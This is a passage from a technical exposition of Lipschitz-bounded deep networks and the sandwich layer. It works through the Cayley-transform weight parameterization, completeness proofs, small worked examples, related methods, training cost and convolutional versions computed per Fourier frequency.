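Wang and Manchester cover all three cases with the first formula by fixing the matrices at the two ends. They set $A_{-1} = I$ and $\Psi_{-1} = \sqrt{\gamma/2}\,I$ at the input, and $\Psi_L = \sqrt{2/\gamma}\,I$ at the output, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The biases stay free because they do not appear in $H$.

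The main text of their paper gives the multiplier as $\tfrac12 \Psi_k^2$, but the appendix proof uses $\Psi_k^2$. With the factor of $\tfrac12$ and the stated end conditions, the corner blocks of $PP^\top$ are $(\gamma/2) I$ and $(2/\gamma) I$ instead of $\gamma I$. The appendix version is correct, and the error does not affect the weight formula or the guarantee.

Each weight matrix depends on the parameters of two neighbouring layers. For example, changing $Y_0$ changes both $B_0$ and $A_0$, and therefore both $W_0$ and $W_1$. Because $A_0A_0^\top = I - B_0B_0^\top$, a larger $B_0$ in the first layer means a smaller $A_0$ in the second. The same network can also be written with separate parameters for each layer, and this form gives the sandwich layer.

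A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows how the formula deals with the non-convex set of admissible weights. For $\gamma = 1$, the incoming weight $a$ and the outgoing weight $c$ are

$$a = \sqrt2\, e^{-d} B_0, \qquad c = \sqrt2\, e^{d} A_0 B_1 .$$

The product $ac$ is $2A_0B_0B_1$. Since $A_0^2 + B_0^2 = 1$, the factor $2A_0B_0$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, as does $B_1$. Hence $|ac| \le 1$, which is the semidefinite condition for this network.

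Setting $A_0 = B_0 = 1/\sqrt2$ and $B_1 = 1$ gives $a = e^{-d}$ and $c = e^{d}$. The weights are $(4, \tfrac14)$ when $d = -\ln 4$ and $(\tfrac14, 4)$ when $d = \ln 4$. The average of these two pairs is not admissible, but the midpoint $d = 0$ gives the weights $(1, 1)$, which are admissible. Any step the optimiser takes in $d$ keeps the weights admissible.

### Training with the formula

The free parameters of an LBDN are the biases $b_k$, the vectors $d_k$ and the matrices $X_k$ and $Y_k$. $Y_k$ has as many entries as the weight matrix $W_k$, so the extra parameters are mainly in $X_k$, a square matrix with one row for each output of the layer. A digit classifier with 784 pixels, two hidden layers of 64 units and ten class scores has 55,050 weights and biases. As an LBDN, it has 63,470 free parameters, 15% more. Some of these are redundant because only the skew-symmetric part of $X_k$ has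 any effect.

Each training step converts the free parameters into weights, runs the network and computes the loss. The gradient then has to pass back through both the network and the conversion. The *Package Overview* for RobustNeuralNetworks.jl, the Sydney group's software, warns that automatic differentiation returns zero gradients if the user builds the network outside the loss function. It also identifies the conversion as the bottleneck in training.

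During training for image classification, the parameters usually change after every call of the network, so the program has to convert them to weights again each time. In reinforcement learning, the program may call the network many times between updates, so it can store the weights and reuse them. After training, a single conversion is enough, as Brau and colleagues point out for parameterized layers generally, and the finished network takes no more computation to run than an unconstrained one.

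Because $Z$ is linear in $X$ but quadratic in $Y$, Wang and Manchester also rescale the two matrices, replacing them with $gX/\|X\|_F$ and $hY/\|Y\|_F$. Here $g$ and $h$ are trainable numbers, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They took this normalisation from earlier work on equilibrium networks.

### A network that computes the absolute value

The whole construction fits on paper for a network with one input, two ReLU units and one output. Take $\gamma = 1$, set $d$, both $X$ matrices and all biases to zero, and let

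$$Y_0 = -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Y_1 = -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} .$$

For the hidden layer, the Cayley transform starts from

$$Z_0 = Y_0^\top Y_0 = \tfrac12 \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad (I + Z_0)^{-1} = \tfrac14 \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{bmatrix},$$

and produces

$$A_0 = \tfrac12 \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B_0 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix} .$$

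For the output layer, $Z_1 = Y_1^\top Y_1 = 1$, which gives $A_1 = 0$ and $B_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}[1 \ \ 1]$. Since $d = 0$, $\Psi_0$ is the identity matrix, and the weights are

$$W_0 = \sqrt2\, B_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_1 = \sqrt2\, B_1 A_0^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} .$$

The network therefore computes $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|$. Both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 2. The construction proves a bound of 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant of the absolute value.

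The matrices behind the proof are

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & 0 \\ 1 & \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & 0 \\ 0 & -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad H = PP^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} .$$

The middle block of $H$ is $2\Lambda_0$ with $\Lambda_0 = I$. Its off-diagonal entry is the product of the second and third rows of $P$, which is $-1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 0$. The $-1$ comes from $V_0$ and the two halves come from $D_0$, so the orthonormal rows make the entry vanish. If we used $\tfrac12 I$ as the multiplier for these weights, $H$ would have a negative eigenvalue and the proof would fail.

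Multiplying out $\|P^\top q\|^2$ for the vector of changes $q = (\Delta x, \Delta z_1, \Delta z_2, \Delta y)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the outputs of the two units, gives

$$q^\top H q = (\Delta x - \Delta z_1 + \Delta z_2)^2 + (\Delta z_1 + \Delta z_2 - \Delta y)^2 .$$

The sum of squares $q^\top Hq$ cannot be negative, and here both squares are zero for every pair of inputs because $z_1 - z_2 = x$ and $z_1 + z_2 = y$. Since $q^\top Hq = \Delta x^2 - \Delta y^2 - S$, where $S$ is the weighted sum of the units' slope inequalities, it follows that $\Delta x^2 - \Delta y^2 = S$. For example, moving $x$ from $-1$ to 1 changes the input by 2 and leaves the output unchanged, so $S = 4$.

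Reversing the sign of one outgoing weight in the network for $|x|$ gives the two-ReLU network for $x$. The semidefinite condition cannot prove a bound below 2 for this new network. Its output slope is the sum of the two units' slopes, while the output slope for $|x|$ is their difference, which is at most 1 in absolute value.

### Which networks the formula can produce

Theorem 3.1 in Wang and Manchester's paper states that the parameterization is complete: a network satisfies the semidefinite condition for $\gamma$ if and only if the LBDN weight formula can produce its weights. Other constructions often guarantee a bound by imposing a stronger condition that is easier to enforce, so they exclude some networks that satisfy the original one.

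The construction gives one direction of the proof, because any choice of free parameters gives $H = PP^\top$, which has no negative eigenvalue. The appendix instead splits $H$ into overlapping pieces that each cover two neighbouring layers, but these pieces correspond to the block columns of $P$.

The other direction starts with weights $W_k$ and a multiplier $\Lambda$ that pass the test, and recovers the free parameters one layer at a time. Set $\Psi_k = \Lambda_k^{1/2}$, so that each entry of $d_k$ is half the logarithm of the corresponding $\lambda_i$. The formula for $W_0$ then gives

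$$B_0 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\gamma}}\, \Psi_0 W_0 .$$

Because $H \succeq 0$, eliminating its first block row and column leaves $2\Lambda_0 - \tfrac1\gamma \Lambda_0 W_0 W_0^\top \Lambda_0 \succeq 0$. Multiplying by $\Psi_0^{-1}$ on the left and right and halving gives $I - B_0B_0^\top \succeq 0$. A matrix without negative eigenvalues has a square root, so there is an $A_0$ with $A_0A_0^\top = I - B_0B_0^\top$. The formula for $W_1$ then determines $B_1$, the same argument gives $A_1$, and so on up to the output layer. If some $A_{k-1}$ has no inverse, as in the network for $|x|$, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.

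The last step runs the Cayley transform backwards:

$$Z = (I - A^\top)(I + A^\top)^{-1}, \qquad Y = -\tfrac12 B^\top (I + Z) .$$

$X$ comes from the skew-symmetric part of $Z$. The inverse exists unless $A$ has the eigenvalue $-1$. We can always avoid this by taking $A$ to be the symmetric square root of $I - BB^\top$, since the eigenvalues of $A$ then lie between 0 and 1. The equation $AA^\top = I - BB^\top$ still holds if we multiply $A$ on the right by an orthogonal matrix, so many settings of the free parameters produce the same network.

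For example, the weights $W_0 = \mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$ and $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12, 2)$ pass the test for $\gamma = 1$ with $\Lambda_0 = \mathrm{diag}(\tfrac14, 4)$. Then $\Psi_0 = \mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12, 2)$ and $d_0 \approx (-0.69, 0.69)$. The first step gives $B_0 = I/\sqrt2$, which leaves $A_0 = I/\sqrt2$, and the formula for $W_1$ gives $B_1 = I$. Inverting the Cayley transform yields $Y_0 \approx -0.414\, I$ and $Y_1 = -I$, with both $X$ matrices zero. The scaling $\Psi_0$ is necessary for this network because with $d_0 = 0$ the norm of $W_0$ could not exceed $\sqrt2$.

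The parameterization is complete only relative to the semidefinite condition, so any looseness in the condition carries over to the LBDN. For example, no choice of free parameters produces the two-ReLU network for $x$ when $\gamma$ is below 2. Adding hidden units does not help. In a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, the units with positive incoming weights are on at the far right and those with negative incoming weights are on at the far left. $W_1W_0$ is therefore the sum of the function's slopes at the two ends, which is 2 for $f(x) = x$. The condition requires $\gamma \ge |W_1W_0|$, so an LBDN of this kind needs $\gamma \ge 2$ to compute $x$ on the whole line.

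A bias solves the problem on a bounded range. The network $\max(0, x + 10) - 10$ equals $x$ for every input above $-10$, and its proven Lipschitz bound is 1.

The looseness can also grow with the width of a layer. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some networks with one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU or tanh units, changing only the biases can move the true constant from 0 to a value proportional to $n$. A simple case has $n$ ReLU units with incoming weight 1, half of them with outgoing weight 1 and half with $-1$. When all the biases are zero, the units cancel and the output is constant. Changing the biases of the negative half so that those units switch on only at $x = 1$ gives a slope of $n/2$ between 0 and 1. Both networks have the same $H$, so with 100 units the semidefinite condition must give the constant function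 a bound of at least 50.

These losses arise for particular weights, and training can lead to other weights that compute a similar function and have a tighter bound. Theorem 3.1 guarantees that such weights are available whenever they pass the test, but not that gradient descent will reach them.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Replacing a matrix by its factors is an established technique in semidefinite programming. *A nonlinear programming algorithm for solving semidefinite programs via low-rank factorization* (Burer and Monteiro, 2003) applies it to problems that minimise a linear function of a symmetric matrix $X$ subject to linear equations and $X \succeq 0$. Substituting $X = RR^\top$ guarantees $X \succeq 0$, but it makes the objective and the equations quadratic in $R$, and the problem is generally no longer convex.

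Homer and Peinado had already used such a substitution to make a relaxation of the maximum-cut problem on graphs unconstrained. Burer and Monteiro made the method practical for larger problems by giving $R$ few columns. Under mild conditions, a problem with $m$ equations has an optimal $X$ whose rank $r$ satisfies $r(r+1)/2 \le m$, so 44 columns are enough for 1,000 equations. In their experiments, the method found optimal solutions quite reliably despite the non-convexity, but their theory only partly explained why.

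Their method still has to enforce the equations, which it does by penalising violations and repeatedly updating the penalties. If we applied it directly to $H$, the equations would include those requiring certain blocks of $H$ and the off-diagonal entries of $2\Lambda_k$ to be zero. In an LBDN, the block-bidiagonal shape of $P$ and the Cayley transform ensure that these equations always hold, so the optimiser has no equations to enforce.

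The Sydney group first removed the constraints for a different kind of network. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) deals with networks in which the hidden units may feed back into one another. The vector $z$ of hidden units is the solution of an equation:

$$z = \sigma(Wz + Ux + b_z), \qquad y = W_o z + b_y .$$

A feed-forward network is the special case in which $W$ contains only the connections from each layer to the next. For a general $W$, the semidefinite condition becomes

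$$2\Lambda - \Lambda W - W^\top \Lambda - \tfrac1\gamma \left( W_o^\top W_o + \Lambda UU^\top \Lambda \right) \succ 0 ,$$

where $\succ 0$ means that all eigenvalues are positive. The paper leaves $U$, $W_o$ and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ free, apart from keeping $\Lambda$ positive with an exponential, and solves for $W$:

$$W = I - \Lambda^{-1} \left[ \tfrac{1}{2\gamma} \left( W_o^\top W_o + \Lambda UU^\top \Lambda \right) + V^\top V + \epsilon I + S \right] .$$

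Here $V$ is a free matrix, $S$ is a free skew-symmetric matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Substituting this $W$ into the condition cancels $S$ and leaves $2V^\top V + 2\epsilon I$, whose eigenvalues are all positive.

The bound added almost nothing to the training time. On MNIST, one pass through the training data took 14.8 seconds with $\gamma = 5$ and 16.1 seconds for an unconstrained equilibrium network. The drawback of an equilibrium network is that the computer must solve an equation for $z$ each time it evaluates the network.

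Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, extended the approach to networks with an internal state. They defined a direct parameterization as one whose parameters can be any vector of real numbers. To guarantee stability, they set the matrix in their condition equal to $X^\top X + \epsilon I$ and computed the weights from its blocks. Because every parameter vector is allowed, drawing parameters at random always produces a stable system.

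In the acyclic version of their networks, the hidden units are numbered and each receives input only from units with lower numbers, so there is no equation to solve. The hidden units' block of the matrix splits into $D - L - L^\top$, where $D$ is diagonal and $L$ is strictly lower triangular. The multiplier is $\tfrac12 D$, and $L$ determines the connections between units, so off-diagonal entries cause no problem in this design.

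A layered network has no connections within a layer or between distant layers, so these entries don't correspond to any of its weights. This is why LBDNs need the special shape of $P$ and the orthonormal rows, and why RobustNeuralNetworks.jl constructs them completely differently from recurrent equilibrium networks. The layered structure also saves memory. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, the dense approach needs a free matrix with at least 100 million entries, whereas the matrices $X_k$ and $Y_k$ for the hidden units have about 19 million in total, plus those for the input and output.

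That earlier paper also uses the Cayley transform. A recurrent equilibrium network can pass its input directly to its output through a matrix whose spectral norm must stay below $\gamma$. Revay and colleagues set this matrix to $\gamma$ times a block of $(I - M)(I + M)^{-1}$, where $M$ is the sum of a free skew-symmetric matrix, a product of the form $X^\top X$ and $\epsilon I$. The LBDN's $Z$ has the same form without the $\epsilon I$ term.

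Later work extends the factorisation to networks with other connection patterns. For residual blocks, Juston and colleagues write the matrix as $LDL^\top$, where $L$ is block lower triangular with identity matrices on its diagonal and $D$ is block diagonal, and require every block of $D$ to have only positive eigenvalues. They report that this allows the same weights as the semidefinite condition, except for borderline cases where the matrix has a zero eigenvalue. The network for $|x|$ with $\gamma = 1$ is such a case, since its $H$ has rank 2 and two zero eigenvalues, so a strictly positive factorisation can only approach it. The LBDN formula can represent this network exactly.

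## The sandwich layer

The LBDN weight formula splits into two halves:

$$W_k = \left( \sqrt2\, \Psi_k^{-1} B_k \right) \left( \sqrt2\, A_{k-1}^\top \Psi_{k-1} \right) .$$

The left half uses only the parameters with index $k$, and the right half uses only those with index $k-1$. Wang and Manchester therefore cut the network in a different place. An ordinary layer consists of a whole weight matrix followed by an activation. A sandwich layer begins in the middle of one weight matrix and ends in the middle of the next, with the activation in between:

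$$h_{\text{out}} = \sqrt2\, A^\top \Psi\, \sigma\!\left( \sqrt2\, \Psi^{-1} B\, h_{\text{in}} + b \right) .$$

A layer with $m$ inputs and $q$ hidden units has $q$ outputs. $B$ is a $q \times m$ matrix, while $A$ and the diagonal matrix $\Psi$ are $q \times q$. As before, the Cayley transform produces $A$ and $B$ together, so that $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$.

To recover the LBDN from a stack of these layers, set $h_0 = \sqrt\gamma\, x$ and $h_{k+1} = \sqrt2\, A_k^\top \Psi_k z_{k+1}$. (The paper prints $z_k$ in this definition, but its recursion requires $z_{k+1}$.) The weight formula then gives $W_k z_k = \sqrt2\, \Psi_k^{-1} B_k h_k$ for every hidden layer, and the network becomes

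$$h_{k+1} = \sqrt2\, A_k^\top \Psi_k\, \sigma\!\left( \sqrt2\, \Psi_k^{-1} B_k h_k + b_k \right), \qquad y = \sqrt\gamma\, B_L h_L + b_L .$$

The output step has no activation and uses only $B_L$, whose norm is at most 1. If every sandwich layer has a Lipschitz bound of 1, the network has the bound $\sqrt\gamma \cdot 1 \cdots 1 \cdot \sqrt\gamma = \gamma$.

This proof multiplies the bounds of the layers, which gave very loose results when those bounds were the spectral norms of the weight matrices. Here the result is no looser than the one from the semidefinite condition, because the stack is the same network as the LBDN. For the two-unit $|x|$ network, the product of the spectral norms is twice the true constant. Dividing the same network into layers at the new place makes its first layer a sandwich layer that outputs $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|x|, |x|)$. This vector has length $|x|$, so the layer's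 Lipschitz constant is 1. The output step also has Lipschitz constant 1.

### Layers as separate parts

Neighbouring layers share no parameters, so changing $Y_0$ alters only the first layer. Each layer satisfies its bound regardless of what its neighbours contain, so a designer can add, remove or replace layers without redoing the proof. Other components with a Lipschitz bound of 1 can go between the layers.

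The Sydney group's package, RobustNeuralNetworks.jl, implements the sandwich layer as SandwichFC. The package's *Model Wrappers* documentation page presents it as a replacement for the standard dense layer in Flux, a Julia machine learning library. To build an LBDN, the user multiplies the input by $\sqrt\gamma$, adds the hidden layers, multiplies by $\sqrt\gamma$ again and finishes with a layer marked as the output. Barbara and colleagues recommend using this chain and the package's dense LBDN interchangeably. In the dense LBDN, $\gamma$ can also be trainable, in which case the designer no longer chooses the bound in advance.

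Separate layers are also easier to test. In the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach and colleagues (2024) pass a batch of inputs through a network and measure the average squared distance from the batch mean after each layer. If every layer has a Lipschitz bound of 1, this number cannot rise. It did rise in the published code for ECO, another type of layer, and computing the spectral norms directly confirmed that the layers exceeded the bound. For an LBDN, the test applies to the vectors $h_k$ but not to the hidden units $z_k$, since an individual weight matrix may amplify differences.

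### Why the layer has a bound of 1

Run a sandwich layer on two inputs and write $\Delta$ for the difference between the runs. Each activation multiplies the change in its input by some slope $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Let $J$ be the diagonal matrix of these slopes. Diagonal matrices commute, so $\Psi J \Psi^{-1} = J$, and the two scalings cancel:

$$\Delta h_{\text{out}} = 2 A^\top J B\, \Delta h_{\text{in}} .$$

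We need to show that $2A^\top J B$ has spectral norm at most 1. The norms of $A$, $J$ and $B$ are each at most 1, but multiplying these bounds shows only that the norm is at most 2. We remove the extra factor of 2 by using the fact that the rows of the combined matrix $[A \ \ B]$ are orthonormal, so it cannot lengthen any vector.

The spectral norm of a matrix $M$ is the largest value of $u^\top M v$ over all unit vectors $u$ and $v$. Put $p = Au$ and $r = Bv$. Then

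$$u^\top (2A^\top J B) v = \sum_i 2 s_i p_i r_i \le \tfrac12 \sum_i s_i (p_i + r_i)^2 \le \tfrac12 \|p + r\|^2 .$$

The first inequality holds because $(p_i + r_i)^2 - 4p_i r_i = (p_i - r_i)^2 \ge 0$ and $s_i \ge 0$. The second holds because $s_i \le 1$. The vector $p + r$ is the product of $[A \ \ B]$ and the vector that stacks $u$ on top of $v$. That stacked vector has length $\sqrt2$, so $\|p + r\|^2 \le 2$ and the whole expression is at most 1.

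This result is Theorem 3.2 in Wang and Manchester's paper. They prove it by treating the layer as a small network with weights $\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B$ and $\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi$, and applying the semidefinite condition with $\gamma = 1$ and $\Lambda = \Psi^2$. Eliminating the two corner blocks of $H$, an operation known as taking Schur complements, leaves

$$2\Psi^2 - 2\Psi BB^\top \Psi - 2\Psi AA^\top \Psi = 2\Psi (I - AA^\top - BB^\top) \Psi = 0 .$$

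The zero matrix has no negative eigenvalue, so the condition holds.

The elementary proof also shows why the activation must never slope downwards. The absolute value function never enlarges a difference, but its slope can be $-1$. If we replace the ReLUs in the sandwich layer from the $|x|$ network with absolute values, the layer outputs $\sqrt2\,(|x|, |x|)$, a vector of length $2|x|$, so its Lipschitz constant is 2.

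MaxMin, which sorts the values in each pair of units, can break the bound in a different way, by moving a value from one unit to another. With $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$, $B = \mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$, $\Psi = I$ and no bias, $B$ feeds only the second unit and $A$ uses only the first, so the output with a ReLU is zero. MaxMin can move the second unit's value to the first, and the two factors of $\sqrt2$ together double it.

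Brau and colleagues list the sandwich layer in a summary table as $A^\top \sigma(Bx + b)$, without $\Psi$ or either $\sqrt2$. This version still satisfies the bound of 1, but by the proof above its Lipschitz constant is at most $\tfrac12$. A stack of ten such layers would shrink the distance between any two inputs by a factor of at least 1,024.

### What the scaling does

Although $\Psi$ drops out of the bound, it can change the function that the layer computes. We can group it with the activation, so that a unit with input $v$ and scaling $e^d$ computes

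$$e^{d}\, \sigma(e^{-d} v + b) .$$

The factor $e^d$ stretches the graph of the activation equally in both directions, which leaves its slopes unchanged. A tanh unit levels off at $\pm e^d$ instead of $\pm 1$. With $d = 2$, it levels off at about $\pm 7.4$ and is almost linear for small inputs, while with $d = -2$ its output stays between about $-0.14$ and $0.14$. The bias moves the centre of the curve to $v = -e^d b$. Wang and Manchester describe this as letting the optimiser search over a rich set of activations.

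That description doesn't apply to ReLU, their default activation. As Kuang and colleagues point out, ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Therefore

$$e^d \max(0, e^{-d} v + b) = \max(0, v + e^d b) ,$$

and $\Psi$ only rescales the bias. Since the bias is already free, a ReLU network with every $d$ fixed at zero can compute the same functions. $\Psi$ was necessary to reproduce the weights $\mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12, 2)$ exactly, but the same function also has a representation with two identity matrices as weights, which needs no scaling. Training $d$ may still affect how quickly the optimiser moves the biases.

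The cancellation of $\Psi$ in the proof is valuable in itself, because the product of spectral norms depends on how the hidden units are scaled. Kuang and colleagues show that rescaling these units in a ReLU network can make the product arbitrarily large without changing the function. For a three-layer network with 100 units per layer, trained on MNIST, the product was 26.78. Choosing the best scaling reduced it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while the semidefinite solver ECLipsE reached 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Scaling alone accounted for about 54% of the solver's improvement. Kuang and colleagues report that in other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, the best scaling gave almost the same bound as the solver.

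### What the two matrices do

$A$ and $B$ set the linear part of the layer. If we replace the activation with the identity function, the scalings cancel and the layer becomes

$$h_{\text{out}} = 2A^\top B\, h_{\text{in}} + \hat b ,$$

where $\hat b$ is a constant vector. Proposition 3.3 in Wang and Manchester's paper states that $2A^\top B$ can be any matrix with spectral norm at most 1, and no other. Theorem 3.2 already rules out larger norms, because the identity is a slope-restricted activation. What remains is to find $A$ and $B$ for a given target matrix.

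Since $AA^\top = I - BB^\top$, the matrices $AA^\top$ and $BB^\top$ have the same eigenvectors. We can therefore pair the singular values $a_i$ of $A$ with the singular values $b_i$ of $B$ so that

$$a_i^2 + b_i^2 = 1 ,$$

and the singular values of $2A^\top B$ are $2a_i b_i$. For a target singular value $s$, we must solve $a^2 + b^2 = 1$ and $2ab = s$. Adding and subtracting these equations gives $(a+b)^2 = 1 + s$ and $(a-b)^2 = 1 - s$, so one solution is

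$$a = \tfrac12 \left( \sqrt{1+s} + \sqrt{1-s} \right), \qquad b = \tfrac12 \left( \sqrt{1+s} - \sqrt{1-s} \right) .$$

The square roots exist exactly when $s \le 1$. For $s = 0.6$, the formulas give $a \approx 0.949$ and $b \approx 0.316$. Both are $1/\sqrt2$ for $s = 1$, while $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ for $s = 0$.

To assemble the matrices, write the target as $W = U_w \Sigma_w V_w^\top$, its singular value decomposition. Place the values $a_i$ and $b_i$ in diagonal matrices $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$, padded with zeros where $W$ is not square, and set

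$$A = U_w \Sigma_a U_w^\top, \qquad B = U_w \Sigma_b V_w^\top .$$

If there are more outputs than inputs, the extra entries of $\Sigma_a$ are 1. All the eigenvalues of this $A$ are positive, so the inverse Cayley transform gives suitable free parameters $X$ and $Y$.

With the activation back in place, suppose $A = I/\sqrt2$ and $B = Q/\sqrt2$, where $Q$ has orthonormal rows. For ReLU, the layer then becomes $\max(0, Qh_{\text{in}} + \Psi b)$, the familiar orthogonal layer followed by an ordinary activation. For other choices of $A$, the layer mixes the hidden units again after the activation.

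The condition $a_i^2 + b_i^2 = 1$ can weaken signals in deep networks. The singular value $2a_i b_i$ reaches 1 only when $a_i = b_i$, and any imbalance shrinks the signal in that direction. If $B = 0$, the layer's output is constant, even though it satisfies the bound of 1. Gradients shrink too, because they pass backwards through the same matrices during training.

Prach and colleagues observed severe gradient shrinkage in a convolutional sandwich network. The gradient norm was 0.104 after the last of five blocks of layers, but only $3.4 \times 10^{-7}$ before the first. The blocks contain 25 convolutions, so the gradient shrank by about 40% per convolution on average. They left the sandwich layer out of their main comparison for this reason. Possible causes include inactive ReLUs and imbalance between $A$ and $B$.

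Wang and Manchester's image classifiers trained successfully, but they had only about seven to twelve layers. They also used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter and so partly compensates for small gradients, whereas Prach and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The shrinkage is therefore a concern for very deep stacks, but it does not show that the layer is untrainable at moderate depth.

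### Running the layer

A dense sandwich layer needs only a few lines of code. Because $I - Z = 2I - (I + Z)$, the Cayley formula for $A^\top$ simplifies to $2(I+Z)^{-1} - I$, so both matrices can be computed from the same inverse.

```
free parameters:
    X (q × q),  Y (m × q),  g_X,  g_Y,  d (q),  b (q)

compute_matrices():
    X1 = g_X * X / frobenius_norm(X)
    Y1 = g_Y * Y / frobenius_norm(Y)
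    Z  = X1 - transpose(X1) + transpose(Y1) @ Y1
    M  = inverse(I + Z)
    A  = transpose(2 * M - I)
    B  = transpose(-2 * Y1 @ M)
    return A, B

forward(h_in):
    A, B = compute_matrices()
    v = sqrt(2) * exp(-d) * (B @ h_in) + b
    z = activation(v)
    return sqrt(2) * transpose(A) @ (exp(d) * z)
```

`@` is matrix multiplication, and `*` is multiplication by a number or entry by entry. `g_X` and `g_Y` are the trainable scales for $X$ and $Y$, and `frobenius_norm` computes $\|\cdot\|_F$.

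The size of $Y$ also determines how much of the signal passes through the layer. When $X$ is zero and $\sigma$ is the identity, the layer preserves length in all $q$ output directions only if every singular value of $Y$ is $\sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$. The Frobenius norm of $Y$ is then $0.414\sqrt q$, or about 9.4 for 512 units. A much smaller `g_Y` would make $B$ small and weaken the signal.

### Cost and stored weights

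Inverting a $q \times q$ matrix takes on the order of $q^3$ operations. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the inverse and the two large products in `compute_matrices` take roughly 400 million multiplications. Applying $B$ and $A^\top$ to a batch of 256 examples takes another 134 million. Only the second number grows with the batch, so larger batches need fewer multiplications per example.

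Each layer has its own inverse, which keeps the amount of computation manageable in deep networks. The inverses for ten layers of 1,000 units take about $10^{10}$ operations in total, compared with about $10^{12}$ for one inverse that covers all 10,000 units.

The sandwich layer also has more parameters than a plain one because it has two matrices. Prach and colleagues say it has about twice as many as other layers of the same width. This is right when the layer has as many inputs as outputs ($m = q$), but the overhead is much smaller for a layer with many inputs and few outputs. To keep model sizes equal in their curve-fitting experiment, Wang and Manchester gave the sandwich network 86 units per layer and the orthogonal network 128.

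Barbara and colleagues trained a network to push a simulated box to a target position and measured how much training time they could save by storing the computed weights. The simulation called the network 200 times between parameter updates. With 512 hidden units, recomputing the weights at each call made training about ten times slower than computing them once per update.

SandwichFC recomputes its matrices at every call, as RobustNeuralNetworks.jl explains, so the package's dense LBDN with stored weights suits such tasks better.

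After training, one can store $A$ and $B$ and never compute the inverse again. Each input then passes through two matrices per layer, so a layer with 512 inputs and outputs needs about 524,000 multiplications instead of the 262,000 needed with a single matrix. If two sandwich layers are adjacent, it is better to multiply the second half of one by the first half of the next and store the product. This product is the weight matrix $W_k$, and using it removes the extra multiplications. If another component separates the two layers, their halves cannot be merged this way.

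## Convolutional sandwich layers and their running cost

Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights (the kernel) across the image and compute the same weighted sum at every position. An image has several channels, such as red, green and blue, and each layer turns its input channels into a new set. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 3-by-3 kernel, a layer has only $64 \cdot 64 \cdot 9 = 36{,}864$ weights.

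A convolution is linear, so in principle we could write it as a matrix and build a dense sandwich layer. For 32-by-32 images with 64 channels, this matrix would have 65,536 rows and columns, or 4.3 billion entries. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, built such matrices to check their method, but beyond 32 channels they no longer fitted in memory. Computing the Cayley transform would also require inverting a matrix of this size at every training step, which takes about $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations.

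### One small matrix per frequency

Most entries in that matrix are zeros or copies of the same few weights. Trockman and Kolter (2021) exploited this structure for orthogonal layers in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, and Wang and Manchester adapted their method to the sandwich layer. The method requires circular convolution, in which a kernel that reaches past one edge of the image wraps around to the opposite edge.

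The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. Shifting a wave around a circular image changes only its phase, which amounts to multiplying it by a complex number. A convolution is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the image, so with one channel it simply multiplies each wave by a number. With $p$ input and $q$ output channels, each frequency $(i, j)$ has its own $q \times p$ complex matrix:

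$$\widetilde{(W * h)}_{ij} = \tilde W_{ij}\, \tilde h_{ij} .$$

The tilde marks the Fourier transform, and $\tilde h_{ij}$ lists the $p$ channels of the image at frequency $(i,j)$. The convolution's matrix therefore becomes block-diagonal, with one small block per frequency. We transpose the convolution by taking the conjugate transpose of each block, and invert it by inverting each block. The Cayley transform uses only sums, products, transposes and an inverse, so we can apply it to each block separately.

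For example, take a row of four pixels with one channel. Let $X$ subtract from each pixel its left neighbour, and set $Y = 0$. Then $Z = X - X^\top$ multiplies the four frequencies by $0$, $2i$, $0$ and $-2i$. The formula $A^\top = (I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z)$ becomes one division per frequency, such as

$$\frac{1 - 2i}{1 + 2i} = -0.6 - 0.8i .$$

All four results have absolute value 1, so $A^\top$ preserves length. Transforming back gives the kernel $(0.2, 0.4, 0.8, -0.4)$. Trockman and Kolter prove that the entries are always real. This kernel covers all four pixels, although the kernel of $X$ covers only two, because the inverse generally spreads a small kernel over the whole image. This makes these layers awkward to run after training.

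### The algorithm line by line

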